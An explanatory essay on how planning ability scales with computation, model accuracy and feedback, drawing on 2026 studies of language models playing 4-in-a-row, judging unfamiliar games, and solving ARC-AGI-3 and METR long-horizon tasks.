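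A planner can save more computation by ignoring moves that merely look poor, as people do, though it may then miss a brilliant sacrifice. If it considers three moves in each position, a thousand times more computation lets it search 6.3 plies deeper. Extra speed therefore helps most when a planner can already identify the few moves worth considering.

### How errors grow

If a planner's prediction error doubles at each step, making its model a thousand times more accurate lets it predict only about ten steps further. An initial error of a millimeter grows to about a meter after ten steps. With the better model, the initial error is a thousandth of a millimeter, which grows to about a millimeter after ten steps and a meter after twenty.

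Collisions between billiard balls magnify prediction errors. A small mistake about where two balls touch leads to a mistake about which way they move afterward, and so to a larger mistake about where they hit the next ball.

Many errors grow more slowly. Someone who paces out a field with steps 1% longer than they think is wrong by about 1 meter after 100 meters and 2 meters after 200. If they were a thousand times more accurate, they could go a thousand times as far before being wrong by a meter. A chess program that knows the rules makes no errors of this kind, because it can work out the position after twenty given moves as exactly as the position after one.

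A planner can also stop errors from growing by checking what happened. If the error doubles at each step but the planner checks the world every five steps, the error never grows to more than 32 times its starting size. So a task can take a week without requiring anyone to predict a week ahead. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems. A programmer doesn't need to foresee those problems, because they can find them by running the program.

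### Which errors spoil a plan

A planner doesn't need to predict everything accurately. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) used a small simulated world to test which prediction errors do harm. The planner had to guide a character across an 8 by 8 grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers it received, six described relevant things, such as where the key was and whether the door was open. The other six described irrelevant things, such as a color and two wandering objects. Before each move, the planner simulated all 256 sequences of four moves and made the first move of the best one.

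The planner used models that followed the true rules but had random errors added to their predictions. Two of these models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152). With the one that had errors only in the irrelevant numbers, the planner reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. With the other, which also had errors in the relevant numbers, it succeeded only 37% of the time. Across 55 models, success had a correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers.

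Small errors often did no harm, even in the relevant numbers. The planner rounded each predicted position to the nearest square, so a prediction off by a quarter of a square still led to the right move. Larger errors did more damage when the planner looked further ahead, because each simulated step started from a position that was already wrong.

Which errors matter depends on the task. A model that often got the color wrong succeeded 97% of the time in the first version but only 82% in a second version, where the color showed which of two goals was safe. A planner that leaves out details to save effort, as people do, may need them for the next problem.

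Wang and colleagues also trained models from recorded experience, and these failed in ways that neither measure of error revealed. One learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. It predicted that a character who reached the key still wouldn't have it, so every plan seemed to end at a locked door. The planner never reached the goal, although the model's total error was similar to that of models with which the planner succeeded 97% of the time. Another model, trained to predict only the relevant numbers, predicted them very accurately on recorded moves. But its simulations soon drifted into situations unlike any in its training, and the planner succeeded 4% of the time.

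These results come from a tiny world where the planner knew the exact value of each position. They still show why a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a machine will plan with it. The model can predict thousands of ordinary steps correctly and still be wrong about the one event the plan depends on.

### What simulation can't find out

The planner that modeled the key incorrectly needed to observe someone picking it up. More simulation wouldn't have helped, because every simulation would have repeated the mistake.

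A planner with unlimited computation and no clues needs about 500 attempts on average to open a safe with a three-digit combination, the same as a person trying numbers in order. If the dial clicks whenever a digit is right, either can find the digits one at a time, in 16 or 17 turns on average. The planner may work out in advance that it should listen for a click, but it still has to turn the dial to hear one.

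A fast simulator can help a planner choose the action it will learn the most from, as EMPA did when it planned to bring unfamiliar objects together. But there is some information that no action can reveal. For example, a company can't learn what a rival will do next month if the rival hasn't decided yet.

### What more search buys in games

Board games such as chess and Go avoid most of these difficulties. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can model exactly what each move does. The main difficulty left is the number of possible futures, the one that extra computation helps with. Machines' success in these games therefore shows what search can achieve in favorable conditions.

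Even there, search is only part of playing well. In the study of people learning 4-in-a-row, planning about one ply deeper accounted for a gain of 36 Elo points, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 55%.

When AlphaZero played Stockfish at chess, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000. AlphaZero still scored 64 points out of 100, counting draws as half, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Better judgment of positions and moves outweighed an almost 900-fold advantage in the number of positions examined. (The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the programs used different hardware and AlphaZero did much more work on each position.)

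Search is harder in StarCraft, a game in which players command armies in real time, because players can see only the parts of the map near their own forces. A planner therefore has to guess what the opponent is doing. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models one hour to write a program that plays the game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people, partly because of the one-hour limit. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it ran against strong opponents, which suggests that thinking could not easily replace information from real games.

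### Do language models plan like the people they learn from?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up people's ways of planning as well as their knowledge. If so, they could share human limits that don't come from their own hardware.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 27 language models play each other in 1,404 games of 4-in-a-row. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the full text was available for 14 of these. The researchers used another language model to turn 9,696 of the texts into search trees, recording each move the player considered and each reply it expected. In a check of 140 texts, the tree's greatest depth matched a person's reading 98.6% of the time.

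The models' longest lines averaged 1.78 plies deep, with individual models averaging between 1.00 and 3.48. Researchers have inferred that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking deeper made no further difference.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models used the deeper positions they had written about. Suppose a model has two possible moves. The first leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply would reduce this to −3. The second leads to a position worth 2, which the best reply would reduce to 1. A planner that uses the whole tree chooses the second move, while one that uses only the position right after its own move chooses the first.

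The shortsighted rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data to analyze. On turns where only one rule predicted the move, the shortsighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The shortsighted rule still takes some account of the future, because it counts threats such as three tokens in a line. Models that seemed to give more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

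The researchers also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Restoring only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper lines as well reduced it only slightly further, to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

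The models therefore seem to have chosen mainly by immediate outcomes, even when they had written about later moves. Alternatively, they may have worked out some of the later moves again without writing them down, in which case deleting the text would have little effect.

The comparison with people's 4 to 6 plies is less reliable, because the two figures come from different methods. The figure for language models is a count of the moves they wrote about, whereas the figure for people comes from a computer model fitted to their choices and may be too high. A fairer comparison would use people who think aloud while playing the same game.

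These language models didn't plan the way human experts do. People who become better at 4-in-a-row search more deeply, whereas the better language models considered more first moves. Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The models' networks may be poor at using the result of a long sequence of moves to revise the value of the first one. The models may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of searching deeply. Or they may misjudge distant positions so often that ignoring them is sensible, which would be a limit any planner can face.

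More thinking still helped the model GPT-OSS-120B, which built larger trees and won more often at the higher of two effort levels. Its network was the same at both levels, so the extra thinking must have caused the improvement.

The models in this study are no longer the newest, and the method is hard to apply to the strongest models because their makers usually publish only summaries of the reasoning. Newer models may also do more of their planning without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks without written reasoning. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. A tree made only from what Astra writes could therefore miss much of its planning.

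### Judging a game before playing it

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge unfamiliar games as people do. It used the same 121 board games as the study of how people plan when they first encounter a game. In one game, three in a row wins on a 5 by 5 board, and the second player may move twice on their first turn. People and language models predicted who would win before playing. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play.

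| Who or what made the predictions | Share of variation in the correct results explained |
|---|---|
| Simulated games with random moves | 0.39 |
| People | 0.62 |
| Simulated games with shallow, novice-like planning | 0.69 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 0.82 |
| Simulated games with search about five plies deep | 0.87 |
| Simulated games with a search that samples many possible continuations | 0.89 |

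Replacing shallow planning with a five-ply search raised the simulated players' score from 0.69 to 0.87. The other search method added almost nothing more.

As OpenAI's models became more accurate, they judged games more like people do, but only up to a point. GPT-5's judgments were closer to perfect play than o3's and further from people's. It was also hard to get GPT-5 to judge games like a novice by instructing it to. So language models can surpass human judgment even though they learn from human writing.

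The models didn't always reach their answers by simulating games. DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning the researchers could read, simulated play less often than it used other methods, such as comparing the game with a familiar one. The models also didn't reason for longer about games that were less like tic-tac-toe. They may therefore lack the skill, which people have to some degree, of matching the amount of thought to the problem.

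### How the strongest models do now

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, so simulation alone isn't enough. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9%.

Astra also learned from less experience than people did. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's action count on each level with the median for the people who finished it. Astra took fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

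It did this by building internal models of the games. It kept notes on the objects, rules and planned moves in a compact code it made up as it played. In a separate test, where it could also run programs, it wrote its own planning software. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle fights and predict where the patrols would go. Another program compared its predictions with what happened, a check that can help a planner catch errors before they build up.

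Memory made a large difference to Astra's scores:

| Amount of reasoning | Could carry forward only its own notes | Kept its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped Astra a great deal when it had to rely on its notes, but made almost no difference when it kept its earlier reasoning. One exception was that, with only its notes, Astra scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at the low setting. People have a similar problem when they lose track of a plan and have to work it out again. In a machine, engineers can largely fix this problem by changing what the system stores.

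ARC Prize points out that these games always respond to an action in the same way and have definite goals. Once a player works out the rules, it can predict the results of its actions exactly, as in chess.

Longer tasks show where planning is still difficult. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These are mostly tasks where a computer can check the result, so a model can find and correct its mistakes as it works.

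Models do worse when nobody can quickly check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

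A lack of feedback could explain much of this, because it makes learning harder for people as well. A model can practice chess or programming millions of times and find out each time whether it succeeded. Someone choosing a research direction may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and may never learn where another would have led. A faster machine could imagine many more alternatives, but it would have few real results to check them against.
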